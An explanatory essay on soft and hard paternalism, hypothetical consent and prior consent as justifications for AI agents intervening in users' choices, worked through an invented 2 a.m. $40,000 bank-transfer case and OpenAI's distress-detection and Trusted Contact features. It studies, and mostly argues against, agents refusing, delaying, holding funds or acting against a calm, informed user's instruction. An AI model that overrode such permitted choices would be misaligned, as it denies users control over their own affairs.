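# Soft Paternalism, Hypothetical Consent and Ulysses Contracts as Justifications for AI Intervention

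## What paternalism is, and how an AI can intervene

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, for that person's own good. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are the standard example. A doctor who keeps a grim diagnosis from a patient may also be acting paternalistically, and so may a husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife. Most of the philosophical debate has been about what the state may do to its citizens, but the same questions arise for a company deciding when its AI system should warn users, slow them down or turn them away.

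These questions become more pressing as AI systems gain the ability to act. A chatbot can only advise a user against a plan, but an AI agent, meaning a system that acts on her behalf through her email, browser or bank account, can stop it. Developers who want to protect users from themselves while respecting their right to run their own lives have three main arguments for intervening: the user's choice was not really voluntary, she would have agreed to the intervention, or she agreed to it in advance.

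### Three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the most widely used analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party, X, acts paternalistically toward another, Y, by doing or omitting something, Z, when three things hold:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Y has not consented to it.
3. X's only reason is the belief that Z will make Y better off, keep Y from becoming worse off, or serve Y's interests or values in some other way.

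The second condition can be met without Y objecting. Someone who does not know that anything is happening has not consented to it, so an agent that holds up a payment for the user's own good without telling her meets the condition even if she never notices.

The third condition excludes much behavior that looks paternalistic. Dworkin's 1972 article *Paternalism* complained that pure examples are hard to find. In one of its cases, the Rhode Island Supreme Court had upheld a helmet law on the ground that injured riders might end up living at public expense, which is a reason about other people. AI companies also have mixed reasons. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists among its goals preventing serious harm "to users or others" and protecting OpenAI's "license to operate". A model's refusal to move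 a user's money could serve both goals.

Grill's reference article *Paternalism* (2012) offers a way around this, which is to call reasons paternalistic instead of acts. The question is then whether "it is for her own good" should count in favor of a given interference, whatever else counts in favor of it. Grill also points out that the benevolence can lie in the justification for an act and not in anyone's motive. For a language model, we can therefore look at the reason its developer could give for the behavior, without settling whether the model has beliefs or cares about its user.

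### Soft and hard, weak and strong

The standard example comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts across an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that a public officer, or anyone else, may grab him and pull him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because being free means doing what one wants, and the man has no wish to end up in the water. But if harm is possible and not certain, Mill thinks only the person crossing can judge whether the reason for doing so is worth the risk. Others should then warn the person but not stop them, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

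The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this into a doctrine in the 1980s. Soft paternalism is the view that others may stop people from harming themselves only when the choice is not voluntary enough, or may step in briefly to find out whether it is. The more is at stake, the more voluntary the choice must be. Hard paternalism is the view that even a sufficiently voluntary choice may sometimes be overruled for the chooser's good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin illustrates the difference by supposing that the man on the bridge speaks Japanese and nobody present can warn him. Both kinds of paternalist will hold him back at first. If it turns out that he knows the bridge is unsafe and means to cross anyway, even in order to die, the soft paternalist has to let him go, while the hard paternalist may still restrain him. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and Arneson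 (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, states his position as the claim that harm people do to themselves by a sufficiently voluntary choice is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. But the distinction can also apply to private individuals, since Mill's rescuer could be any passer-by.

Weak and strong paternalism differ in what the intervener may correct. A weak paternalist may correct only the means people choose to reach their own ends. If a driver really prefers safety to convenience, a weak paternalist may make him wear a seat belt, since going without one is a poor way to get what he wants. A strong paternalist may also correct the ends themselves, and would make a rider wear a helmet even if he sincerely values the wind in his hair above his safety. Dworkin's other example is a man about to jump from a window. If the man thinks he will float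 to the ground, he is wrong about a fact, and a weak paternalist may restrain him. If he jumps because he believes in being spontaneous, his mistake (if it is one) is about values, and only a strong paternalist may restrain him.

Paternalism can be both weak and hard, though people often conflate the two distinctions. Suppose a driver prefers safety and knows the accident figures, but leaves his seat belt off because he can't be bothered. Forcing him to wear it is weak paternalism because it corrects only his means. It is also hard paternalism if his choice is voluntary enough. Similarly, a developer who promises that an assistant will only ever steer users toward their own goals is promising weak paternalism, but hasn't said whether the assistant will overrule voluntary choices to do so.

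Here "soft paternalism" always has Feinberg's sense, which depends on whether the person's choice is voluntary. Many writers, especially economists, instead use the phrase for mild interference, as Grill notes. Coons and Weber, in the *Introduction* to the collection *Paternalism: Theory and Practice* (2013), mention another use, for paternalism that imposes no values or ends on anyone. Both of these other senses fit the "nudges" of the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which are changes in how a choice is presented that forbid nothing and leave the incentives much as they were. Examples include putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria and enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. In Feinberg's sense, grabbing a man by the coat is soft paternalism if he doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, even though the treatment is rough. A tactful pop-up that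 steers a well-informed adult away from a risk she has chosen is mild, but it isn't soft paternalism, because it works against a voluntary choice.

### A transfer at 2 a.m.

One invented case illustrates all the arguments that follow. A user has given an AI agent access to her bank account, and at 2 a.m. she tells it to send $40,000 of her savings to an online investment. The case has four versions.

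- The uninformed version: she does not know that the transfer is irreversible.
- The manic version: she is in a manic episode, a period of abnormally high mood and energy in which people often spend recklessly.
- The calm version: she is calm, she knows the facts, and she wants the risk.
- The advance-refusal version: last month she told the agent to refuse requests like this one, and tonight she is telling it to go ahead.

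The typed instruction could be the same, word for word, in all four. The agent has roughly six things it can do about it, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Inform her, for instance that the bank cannot recall the money once it has gone.
2. Ask her something, such as whether she wants to send the whole amount tonight.
3. Delay, by holding the transfer until morning.
4. Refuse to help, and leave her to make the transfer some other way.
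5. Alert a third party, perhaps her sister or the bank's fraud desk.
6. Act against her instruction, for example by moving the savings into an account that she cannot touch for a week.

Informing barely counts as interference. Mill would let the law require a warning label on poison because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in the bottle, and Dworkin in 1972 put truth-in-advertising laws outside paternalism for much the same reason. Asking takes her a few seconds. Delay is a greater imposition, since the price may move overnight, but it is the soft paternalist's characteristic tool because it gives time to find out what she knows and what state she is in. Alerting her sister leaves all her options open, at least until the sister acts, but it ranks high on the list because it takes away her control over who knows about her money.

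The order is only rough, because force is not the only thing people mind. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), compares two husbands of an overworked wife. One arrives at her office, having rescheduled her meetings, and takes her sailing for the weekend over her meek protests. The other always "respects" her choices but hides her phone where she is likely to forget it, gets their daughter to call and say she misses her, and delays passing on messages from work. The second husband uses less force but behaves worse. Cornell argues that paternalism wrongs people in the way an insult does, by implying that they cannot judge well for themselves, and many small interventions can imply this more strongly than one big one. The example applies only partly to AI, because Cornell grants that the marriage matters, and a bank agent has no such relationship to excuse a sudden use of force.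 The complaint about the second husband applies better, since an assistant that adds a short lecture to every payment may be more objectionable than one that balks at a payment once a year.

OpenAI's present rules stay near the mild end of the list, with informing and asking, at least for everyday regrets. The company revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as built on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment and risks "paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may raise considerations that could change the user's mind, but it must not treat its forecast of what the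 user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

### Whether a refusal interferes with anything

Refusal is the hardest of the six to classify. On one common understanding, liberty is the availability of an adequate range of options. A chatbot that declines to help with a transfer removes no option from a user who has her bank's app on the same phone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's ability to manage money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father does not seem to interfere with the child's liberty or, on most conceptions, autonomy. Users mostly have no claim to an AI's help either.

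By contrast, a definition by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, which Cornell quotes in full, counts some omissions as paternalistic. A treats B paternalistically when A substitutes A's own judgment for B's, on a matter that legitimately lies within B's control, because A thinks that judgment better. Cornell gives the example of a host who serves no dessert. The guests have no complaint if the host is saving money, but they do if the host thinks they are getting a little overweight. Coons and Weber describe friends who keep quiet about tonight's concert so as not to tempt someone. The friends would have been free to say nothing out of indifference, but their benevolent motive gives that person grounds to object. By this test, an agent that turns her down because it thinks the investment is foolish acts paternalistically, while one that turns her down because it cannot make transfers does not.

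The word "legitimately" is a weak spot in Shiffrin's definition. Coons and Weber object that people largely agree about which acts are paternalistic but disagree widely about which matters are a person's own business. That would be odd if whether an act is paternalistic depended on whose business it concerns. Grill calls the boundary of legitimate control "largely an unsolved puzzle". The puzzle matters less in the transfer case than elsewhere, because what an adult does with her own savings is about as clearly her own business as anything could be.

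Even someone who rejects Shiffrin's view and considers only a person's options has to judge an agent's refusal to help differently when the agent controls access to those options. Dworkin's 1972 list of paternalistic measures includes rules about which contracts the courts will uphold. A court that declines to enforce a contract is, strictly, only withholding its help, but no one else can enforce it, so the refusal can defeat the plan. An agent is in the court's position if all of a user's payments run through it and she no longer has the passwords. It is nearly in that position if it is her only practical way to pay, for example because she is blind and the bank's app does not work with her screen reader, or because the offer closes at eight and the bank's phone line opens at nine.

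Between these extremes, the degree of interference depends on how much harder the agent makes the choice. Mill observed of taxes on drink that every increase of price is a prohibition to those who cannot pay it, and Grill sees no clear line between burdening a choice and preventing it. A refusal interferes very little if she can do the same thing in another app in five minutes. It also matters whether the agent returns control of the account, since people who hire a professional to manage their finances can normally take the job back whenever they like. An agent that refuses and returns control has declined a task, but one that refuses and keeps control has come close to the last item on the list, acting against her instruction.

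### Three ways to justify stepping in

Soft paternalism would let the agent intervene because her choice is not voluntary enough, which may be true in the uninformed and manic versions. Hypothetical consent would let it intervene because she would have agreed under specified conditions, such as knowing the facts or having slept on it. Prior consent would let it intervene because she did agree, last month. The most demanding form of prior consent is the Ulysses contract, in which a person authorizes others to override a wish that she expects to have later but rejects now.

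On Mill's reasoning about the bridge, Dworkin's first condition is not met, because stopping a man from doing what he does not want to do is no real interference. Prior consent means the second is not met, provided that last month's consent still holds tonight. It also comes closest to what *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls "consented guidance", where users authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their deeper goals. The paper contrasts this with "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets or enforces those goals. Hypothetical consent is the least secure justification because, as Grill stresses, it is not strictly consent at all. Grill adds that appealing to it whenever people fail to foresee the full consequences of their actions would license far more interference than Mill would have accepted.

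None of the three justifications fits the calm version easily. The user knows what she is doing, has left no instruction to stop her, and would say no if the agent asked to. An agent that blocks the transfer anyway, for her own good, is practicing hard paternalism. Some philosophers defend that, but they have to defend it as overruling a voluntary choice.

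## Soft paternalism: how voluntary a choice must be

A soft paternalist must leave the calm user alone because her choice is voluntary enough, but may stop the manic user if hers is not. The doctrine therefore depends on how voluntary a choice must be. The fullest attempt to answer this is Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986), one of his four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law. Feinberg begins with a conflict he expects many readers to feel. They resent being told how to run their lives, yet some laws that seem to do just that strike them as sensible. He tries to show that the sensible laws protect people from dangerous choices that are not truly their own. If he is right, these laws respect people's self-government, and nobody has to defend them by claiming that the state knows best.

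### Foolish choices and involuntary ones

Feinberg distinguishes whether a choice is voluntary from whether it is reasonable. To judge whether a risk is reasonable, he considers how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely the act is to achieve its goal, how much that goal matters to the person, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. Outsiders can often estimate the probabilities correctly, but they are badly placed to judge how much the goal matters. They can't work out whether climbing Everest, or giving up two years' income to write a novel, is worthwhile for someone else. Feinberg doubts that even the climber or the novelist could calculate this.

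A sane person can make choices that other sane people find unreasonable. Feinberg thinks this of people who won't fasten their seat belts or give up cigarettes. He also describes gamblers and adventurers who prefer excitement now to comfort later, find prudence dull, and have no regrets when they lose. They may rarely stop to think before they act, but Feinberg considers their choices voluntary because those choices express settled values. A careful man who loses count of his glasses and gets drunk is different, because getting drunk doesn't reflect his values.

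Hard and soft paternalists agree about many cases. Both would let a drunk man order a ham sandwich, because it will do no harm, but would stop him from driving at high speed, even on an empty private road. They disagree about foolish but voluntary risks, and the stricter the standard for "voluntary", the fewer choices fall into that group.

### Standards that are too low and too high

Aristotle counted an act as voluntary unless the person did it under compulsion or through ignorance of the circumstances, and he read both exceptions narrowly. A ship's captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily, and so does a man who does something base because a tyrant holds his parents and children. Infants, animals, drunkards and men in a rage may also act voluntarily, provided they know the basic facts and no outside force is moving their limbs. Feinberg points out that this suited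 Aristotle's purpose of identifying the acts that deserve praise or blame. People can ask whether the captain showed good judgment in the storm, but not if a gust blew him over the side. The test is far too weak for deciding when to protect someone. A soft paternalist could not help a man acting under a drug-induced illusion, or a woman signing a contract without grasping what it will do to her, because the test would class both acts as voluntary.

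Aristotle's idea of deliberate choice requires much more: time, information, a clear head and well-developed powers of reasoning. Feinberg adopted this standard in a 1971 article, *Legal Paternalism*, which drew much criticism, and he gave it up in *Harm to Self*. People do few things after real deliberation. If all their other choices counted as not voluntary enough, others could step in whenever someone did something dangerous in a hurry, in high excitement or in low spirits. Soft paternalism would then permit nearly as much interference in practice as hard paternalism does.

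More demanding still is a "perfectly voluntary choice", one free of every defect that law or morality ever takes into account. Feinberg sorts the defects into five groups:

- **Incompetence.** The chooser is, for example, an infant, insane or comatose.
- **Coercion.** Someone threatens the chooser, a natural danger leaves only a choice of evils, or a hard bargainer exploits a much stronger position.
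- **Manipulation.** The influence is subtler than a threat, as with subliminal messages or suggestions made under hypnosis.
- **Ignorance.** The chooser lacks the facts, or is wrong about where each option is likely to lead.
- **Temporary distortion.** The chooser acts on impulse or is exhausted, agitated, enraged, depressed, manic, drunk, in pain, in the grip of a compulsion or very short of time.

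Few people could recall making a choice that passed every test. Some of the tests are also wrong for particular choices. Someone can voluntarily place a losing bet despite a false belief about how it will turn out. A man can voluntarily decide, in anger, to stop doing favors for someone who has wronged him. Judges at a diving contest can decide voluntarily even though they have only a minute. A little tiredness may even help a nervous person think by calming them.

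Feinberg also adopts Aristotle's distinction between acting in ignorance and acting because of it. Someone who would have done the same thing with full knowledge acts in ignorance, but not because of it. Her ignorance counts against the choice only because onlookers can't be sure that it made no difference.

### A bar that rises with the stakes

Feinberg's solution is to require a choice to be more voluntary when the harm it risks is greater. He says the soft paternalist wants only to spare people harms they have not truly chosen to suffer or risk, not to eliminate all nonvoluntary behavior. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, a friend might mention it but should not grab the jar. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the friend must stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. If he fully understands what it is, the friend may not continue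 to use force.

How voluntary a choice must be depends on how serious and how likely the harm is. A drunk man who mistakes a shallow, icy pond for a deep, warm pool risks only an unpleasant shock, so a warning is enough. If he wants to jump into a stream deep enough to drown in, an onlooker should question him closely before letting him. Feinberg suggests that the standard of voluntariness may be lower for a 20% chance of serious injury than for a 50% chance.

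The standard of voluntariness should also be higher when the harm is irrevocable, because nobody can later correct a mistake about whether the choice was voluntary. Death is the obvious case, though Feinberg adds that death is not equally bad for everyone. The standard can be lower for a very old patient in terrible, incurable pain than for a depressed young person. But because death is final, the standard must stay above some minimum in every such case.

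Feinberg's example of an addictive drug shows how much he demands near the top of the scale. Someone who does not know that heroin is addictive is in the same position as the man with the arsenic. Someone who knows it is addictive but expects to settle on a steady dose, as with caffeine, is still mistaken about the risk, given Feinberg's assumption that the craving keeps growing. The man might learn that too and reply that a short life of intense pleasure suits him. Feinberg is still not satisfied if the man has only "a dim cognitive awareness" of the danger, and suggests that he talk to advanced addicts and to people who have tried to quit. If he understands all this and still wants the drug, his choice is voluntary.

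The standard also depends on which background circumstances we judge the choice against. A prisoner nine years into a fifty-year sentence agrees to spend a year as the subject of a dangerous medical experiment, in exchange for release after serving ten years in total. Compared with a free man, he had little choice, because his hatred of prison life put him under almost as much pressure as a gunman's threat would. If we take his imprisonment as given, his agreement can still be voluntary, so long as nobody drugged him, threatened him with solitary confinement or lied about the danger. Feinberg thinks the right background depends on why we are asking whether the choice was voluntary. A severe headache may invalidate a person's consent to something complicated, but it would be silly to say it invalidates their decision to take an aspirin.

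### Stepping in to find out

The American legal scholar Pope (2004) explains in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* that a soft paternalist may act on a mere suspicion that a choice is not voluntary, because someone has to find out whether it is, and a temporary interference may be the only way.

High stakes can justify such a check. Feinberg thinks experience can too, if it shows that people rarely do a certain kind of thing voluntarily and more often do it by mistake or in a disturbed state. For example, a policeman who sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand with an ax may use force to stop him, on the presumption that no one in his right mind would choose to do it. Doe must then have a chance to rebut the presumption. Feinberg imagines a tribunal that collects evidence and hears from Doe but doesn't make him prove that he is calm and competent. The tribunal should require better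 evidence the stronger the presumption and the graver the harm, but the presumption doesn't by itself raise the standard of voluntariness.

The tribunal must decide whether the choice is really Doe's, not whether it is wise. Even a bad reason for wanting the hand removed would help his case if it made a baffling act easier to understand.

Feinberg warns that few kinds of choice can clearly be presumed not voluntary enough. He accepts that presumption for a few kinds of self-mutilation that psychiatrists regard as symptoms, and for some typical mistakes such as walking onto an unsafe bridge. He rejects it for suicide because people kill themselves for such different reasons. Onlookers may hold back a suicidal person because death is grave and final, but they may not assume from the plan alone that the person's mind is disordered.

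This caution applies especially to a company that holds records of millions of users, because it could find statistical patterns almost anywhere in them. Suppose the records show that most people who send large sums at night later regret it. That pattern alone would not establish a presumption of Feinberg's kind, because people also regret voluntary choices that turn out badly. The company would need evidence that such people were usually confused, pressured or unwell when they sent the money.

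### Whether the sliding bar lets hard paternalism back in

An obvious objection is that two people in exactly the same state of mind may be treated differently because one risks a bruise and the other a broken neck. The severity of the harm then seems to justify the intervention, as it does for a hard paternalist. Feinberg anticipates this objection and answers that the aim is always to prevent harm that the person has not truly chosen. Anyone whose choice is voluntary enough may go ahead, however dreadful the likely result, whereas a hard paternalist could still forbid it.

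For this answer to hold, Feinberg has to keep the worth of the person's goal out of the calculation. He says a risk of a given size seems unreasonable either because a safer route to the goal exists or because the goal isn't worth the risk. If the person hasn't heard of the safer route, others should tell him, and if he then prefers the dangerous way for its own sake, they have to let him take it. But if they demand a more voluntary choice because his goal seems worthless to them, they are putting their own values in place of his, and Feinberg rejects that as a compromise with hard paternalism.

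He allows one exception, for preferences so bizarre that they suggest insanity. To avoid circular reasoning, he says that nobody may infer an illness from the choice alone and then dismiss the choice as a product of the illness. In his example, a Mr. Roe asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe says he wants it because it will harm him, the doctor has reason to look for signs of derangement or severe depression. If there are none, and no spouse or child needs protecting, the state may not interfere.

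If Roe says instead that the pleasure is worth the damage, his case is what Feinberg calls the "litmus test" for telling a paternalist from a liberal. Feinberg sides with Roe, at least where the drug is harmful in the way nicotine is. Choosing a drug that gave an hour of mild euphoria and then an agonizing death would again raise the suspicion that Roe is insane. Feinberg would let the state keep reminding smokers of the medical facts, and perhaps tax cigarettes, but not ban them.

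The answer meets the objection as stated, but an intervener's values can still affect how grave it judges a harm to be, and that judgment comes before any demand for a more voluntary choice. Feinberg admits that the word "harm" may hide a value judgment. He imagines a mystic who damages his liver with drug-induced trances and thinks of physical health as a distraction, so he considers slight what a doctor would call serious damage. Feinberg replies that laws must speak in general terms, and proposes a special board to hear the exceptions. An AI agent deals with one person at a time, so it has less excuse for applying a general measure of harm. If its developer treats lost savings as a grave harm and a lost opportunity as no harm, the agent will question bold users closely and let cautious ones proceed, though both may be choosing according to their own values.

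The standard of voluntariness could also be too high. If no real person could meet it for a grave harm, it would affect the user in the same way as a ban. Feinberg criticized his own 1971 standard for this, and sending a well-informed man to interview addicts is nearly open to the same criticism.

### Mistakes that people insist on making

The hardest case for the theory is someone who has heard the facts and doesn't believe them. In 1980 the philosopher Richard Arneson objected that Feinberg's account made every mistaken choice nonvoluntary to some extent, including ordinary misjudgments about how to get what one wants. He proposed asking whose fault the mistake was. On his view, others may stop the man on Mill's bridge because he could not have known that it was unsafe. If a sign in large letters had warned him, nobody would have had grounds to hold him back even for a moment.

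Feinberg accepts part of this. He thinks people have a right to make their own mistakes about what matters most to them, provided their minds are clear and no one has misled them. He treats mistakes about plain matters of fact differently. Suppose a diner's salt shaker contains arsenic, and he takes a bystander's warning as a joke and picks up the shaker. The diner is being pigheaded and the mistake is now his own fault, but Feinberg would still stop him by force, because he has chosen to salt his food, not to poison himself. Letting him die would be "an odd way of showing respect for his autonomy". Feinberg says the same about a pedestrian who reads the sign on the bridge and dismisses it as a lie.

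The exception applies only when the intervener is close to certain. Feinberg's Dr. Brink is a brilliant maverick who has spent ten years building wings out of a plastic he invented. Most other scientists think his experiments are flawed, but nobody knows whether the wings will work. Dr. Brink is therefore allowed to jump, but an eccentric who means to fly from a rooftop on cloth-wrapped iron wings is not, because everyone else knows what will happen.

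Most people would probably knock the shaker out of the diner's hand. Still, this is where Feinberg's view comes closest to hard paternalism. The diner is a competent adult who has heard the warning and made up his mind, and the only justification for overruling him is that someone else knows better. People claim to know better far more often than they do, so the exception is safe only if whoever uses it applies it to what is known and not to what is merely likely.

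### Whether Feinberg stretches the word "soft"

Feinberg wanted to show that the law can do without hard paternalism, because every reasonable restriction has a softer justification. Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, replies that this argument seems to work only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. Pope wants officials to admit when they are overruling voluntary choices, so that others can criticize their actual reasons, but he doesn't want to abolish the restrictions.

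In his dissertation, *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope (2002) had already defended hard paternalism openly, but only under seven conditions. Among other things, the harm must be significant, the evidence must be strong, the chance of success must be high, and there must be no morally preferable alternative that restricts autonomy less, such as soft paternalism.

One law that tests the charge requires anyone who goes into the woods during hunting season to wear bright red. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson recounts how Feinberg would defend it. Some people would wear dull clothes without thinking, so they would not be taking the risk voluntarily. Injured hikers may end up in hospital at public expense, and a hunter who shoots someone by accident suffers too. The hiker who knows the danger and doesn't mind it loses his freedom only as a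 side effect of protecting these other people.

Arneson then changes the example so that everyone in the woods knows the danger, the young hikers have a culture of flamboyant risk, they carry insurance that covers the costs, and the hunters feel no guilt when they hit one. He still finds the law obviously sensible. Readers who agree must have had a hard paternalist reason for supporting it all along, though anyone who thinks these changes remove the justification for the law can still accept Feinberg's view.

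The best defense of Feinberg is that he doesn't stretch the concept of voluntariness where it would help him most. He could have avoided the problem of Mr. Roe by declaring that nobody voluntarily trades health for pleasure. Arneson, who rejects the theory, praises him for not playing "fast and loose" with voluntariness to get around awkward cases. The side-effect argument is also a reasonable one for a statute, since a legislature can't assess each hiker individually.

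This argument is much weaker for an AI agent, because the agent can ask the user. If a developer blocks all large transfers at night because some users are confused, protecting those users doesn't require blocking a calm user too, unless the agent would learn nothing by asking her.

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg called autonomy a "moral trump card". Pope reports that Feinberg later granted, in the last volume of his treatise in 1988, that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though very little and rarely if ever enough to override a person's autonomy. Pope calls this recanting, while Feinberg called the concession trivial. It may well be trivial for the criminal law, where the penalties are severe, but it matters more for a ten-second pause before a payment, because a very slight reason might be enough to justify so small an imposition.

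### Whether voluntariness can bear the weight

In his main criticism of Feinberg, Arneson (2005) doubts that voluntariness, even if perfectly defined, matters as much as Feinberg needs it to. He thinks the soft paternalist faces opponents on two sides. Hard antipaternalists, on one side, would leave competent, uncoerced adults alone even when they are confused. Feinberg likens a person's right to run his own life to a nation's sovereignty, and Arneson uses the comparison against him. A nation may base its economic policy on delusions, and nobody thinks that the United States could send troops into Mexico to correct a false theory.

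The soft paternalist cannot justify interfering with confused choices by saying that they can ruin people's lives, because voluntary choices can ruin lives just as thoroughly and he protects those. His case then depends entirely on the difference between a choice that is just voluntary enough and one that falls just short, and Arneson warns against making a "fetish" of that difference.

Feinberg has a partial answer to the comparison with nations. Even a sovereign state has rules about what counts as its decision, so an order forged in the president's name is not the country's policy. A test of voluntariness can likewise separate a person's decisions from things she merely said. This works well for delirium and hypnosis but less well for factual mistakes, since a policy that a government properly adopts on false information is still its policy.

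Hard paternalists take the other side, and Arneson supports them with the case of the Pouting Young Adult. Tom wants to kill himself because he has lost a job, a partner, or a rabbit he hoped to adopt from a shelter. He is not ill or deceived, and he knows he would get over the disappointment if he lived. Arneson thinks a theory that forbids stopping him by force has gone badly wrong.

Feinberg's rules would at least make Tom wait. They set a strict standard of voluntariness for choosing death, and they count a gripping mood as a defect in voluntariness. Tom's disappointment may also fade while others find out whether he means it. But Arneson has stipulated that the choice is voluntary enough. If it is, Feinberg must let Tom act on it, and anyone who can't accept that is a hard paternalist, at least about death.

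Arneson also raises a point about fairness, which is that some people, through no merit of their own, are better at making choices than others. A rule that protects all sufficiently voluntary choices suits good choosers, who would gain little from being overruled, but leaves bad choosers to the results of their decisions. He therefore calls antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". This should trouble a developer whose product serves both groups, and it is a strong reason to inform, question and delay users generously. It is a weaker argument for overruling them, because Arneson grants that it counts only within the part of morality that deals with well-being, whereas Feinberg's case rests on a right.

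Shafer-Landau (2005) also has doubts, writing in *Liberalism and Paternalism* that Feinberg's case once convinced him but that he is now less sure. Arneson's criticisms are strongest against Feinberg's claim that a voluntary choice is always decisive. They are weaker against Feinberg's account of what makes a choice voluntary, which a hard paternalist can also use, since even Pope would try the softer methods first.

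### Three versions of the transfer

The user in the uninformed version doesn't know that she can't get her $40,000 back. The agent can tell her this in one sentence, so soft paternalism gives it no reason to do more than that and wait for her reply. If she says she would have sent the money anyway, her ignorance made no difference and the transfer should go through.

She might instead answer that the agent is wrong and that banks always refund people. If the agent knows this bank's rules for certain, she is like the diner with the arsenic. Feinberg would let the agent keep holding the money while it shows her the rules, but on Arneson's 1980 view the warning she has already had is enough. If they disagree about whether the investment will pay off, neither knows, and she has the same right to be wrong as Dr. Brink.

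The standard of voluntariness should depend on how the loss would affect her. Feinberg counts losses that people can recoup as reparable harms, so an irreversible transfer is not automatically an irrevocable harm. Losing $40,000 is a setback if she is thirty and has a good salary, but the loss may be permanent if she is seventy and it is all she has. In the second case, the agent should take more care to establish that she understands.

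Feinberg lists mania among the distortions, and with this much money at stake the manic user's choice is probably not voluntary enough. The agent still needs evidence of mania other than the transfer itself, or its reasoning will be circular. She may have told it about her diagnosis, or her messages over the past three nights may have been frantic and unlike her. Even then she can order a pizza without an inquiry, for the same reason that the drunk man can have his ham sandwich. Waiting until morning gives the agent time to find out more, but manic episodes commonly last a week or longer. If the agent establishes that she is manic, it has a reason to hold the money until the episode ends, but no longer than that if she still wants the investment.

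In the calm version the agent may check, because the sum is large and people are often tired at 2 a.m., though the hour alone is weak evidence, since a nurse on night shifts may do all her banking then. It can ask whether she knows that the transfer is final and whether she wants to send it tonight. She doesn't have to convince it that the investment is good, and once she has answered clearly, it has learned what it was entitled to know. If it asks a third time, holds the money until morning just to be safe, or demands a better answer because the investment looks silly, it is calling hard paternalism soft, as Pope accuses Feinberg of doing. A developer who wants it to hold the money anyway can use Arneson's arguments, but should then tell users that the agent will sometimes overrule them when they know exactly what they are doing.

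## Whether an AI can tell that a choice is not voluntary

The manic user and the calm user may type the same sentence at 2 a.m., but soft paternalism lets an agent hold only the manic user's money. In a typed conversation, the agent has only the user's words, the time, the account's history and anything it has kept from earlier conversations. Companies already use such evidence to judge their users' state of mind, and laws in California and China now require some companies to act on it. Most of their systems look for distress, danger or youth. Any of these can be a sign that a choice isn't voluntary enough, but a person can be upset or at risk and still know exactly what she is doing.

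### What deployed systems look for

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company trains its models to recognize psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, and unhealthy attachment to the model itself. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the models' own. ChatGPT tries to calm such conversations down, avoids agreeing with delusions and points people to crisis lines. It also passes some sensitive conversations to safer models and suggests breaks during long sessions. The company estimated how common the signs were in October 2025:

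| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

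OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count and that small changes in method can alter the totals substantially. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would report a 0.1% rate of mania, higher than the 0.07% in the table, even if nobody was manic.

Most of ChatGPT's responses amount to informing or asking, the mildest of the six things an agent can do, but a few go further. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to offer crisis resources instead. It also describes alerts to other people, which parents could already receive about a linked teenager's account. Since May 2026, an adult can also name someone for ChatGPT to notify. If the monitoring software detects a possibly serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may contact this person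 and suggests ways for her to start the conversation herself. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the alert, and aims to decide within an hour. The alert gives only the general reason, without any of the chat.

OpenAI lets software raise a suspicion but wants a person to confirm it before anyone else is told. Its description includes no step at which the user can give her side to the reviewers, whereas Feinberg's tribunal hears from John Doe before it decides about his hand.

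### What the accuracy figures measure

OpenAI tested the October 2025 version of GPT-5 on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. According to its automated grading, the model behaved as the company wanted in 92% of the conversations about mental health, up from 27% for the August version. The score rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to draw bad replies, so the failure rate should be lower in ordinary use.

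These scores rate the model's replies, and a reply can be good even if the model misjudges the user. For example, gentle advice to sleep on a decision suits a manic user and does little harm to a calm one. But before a bank lets an AI agent put a hold on a customer's money, it needs to know how many impaired users the agent's detector misses and how many unimpaired users it flags. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, but doesn't give a figure for either.

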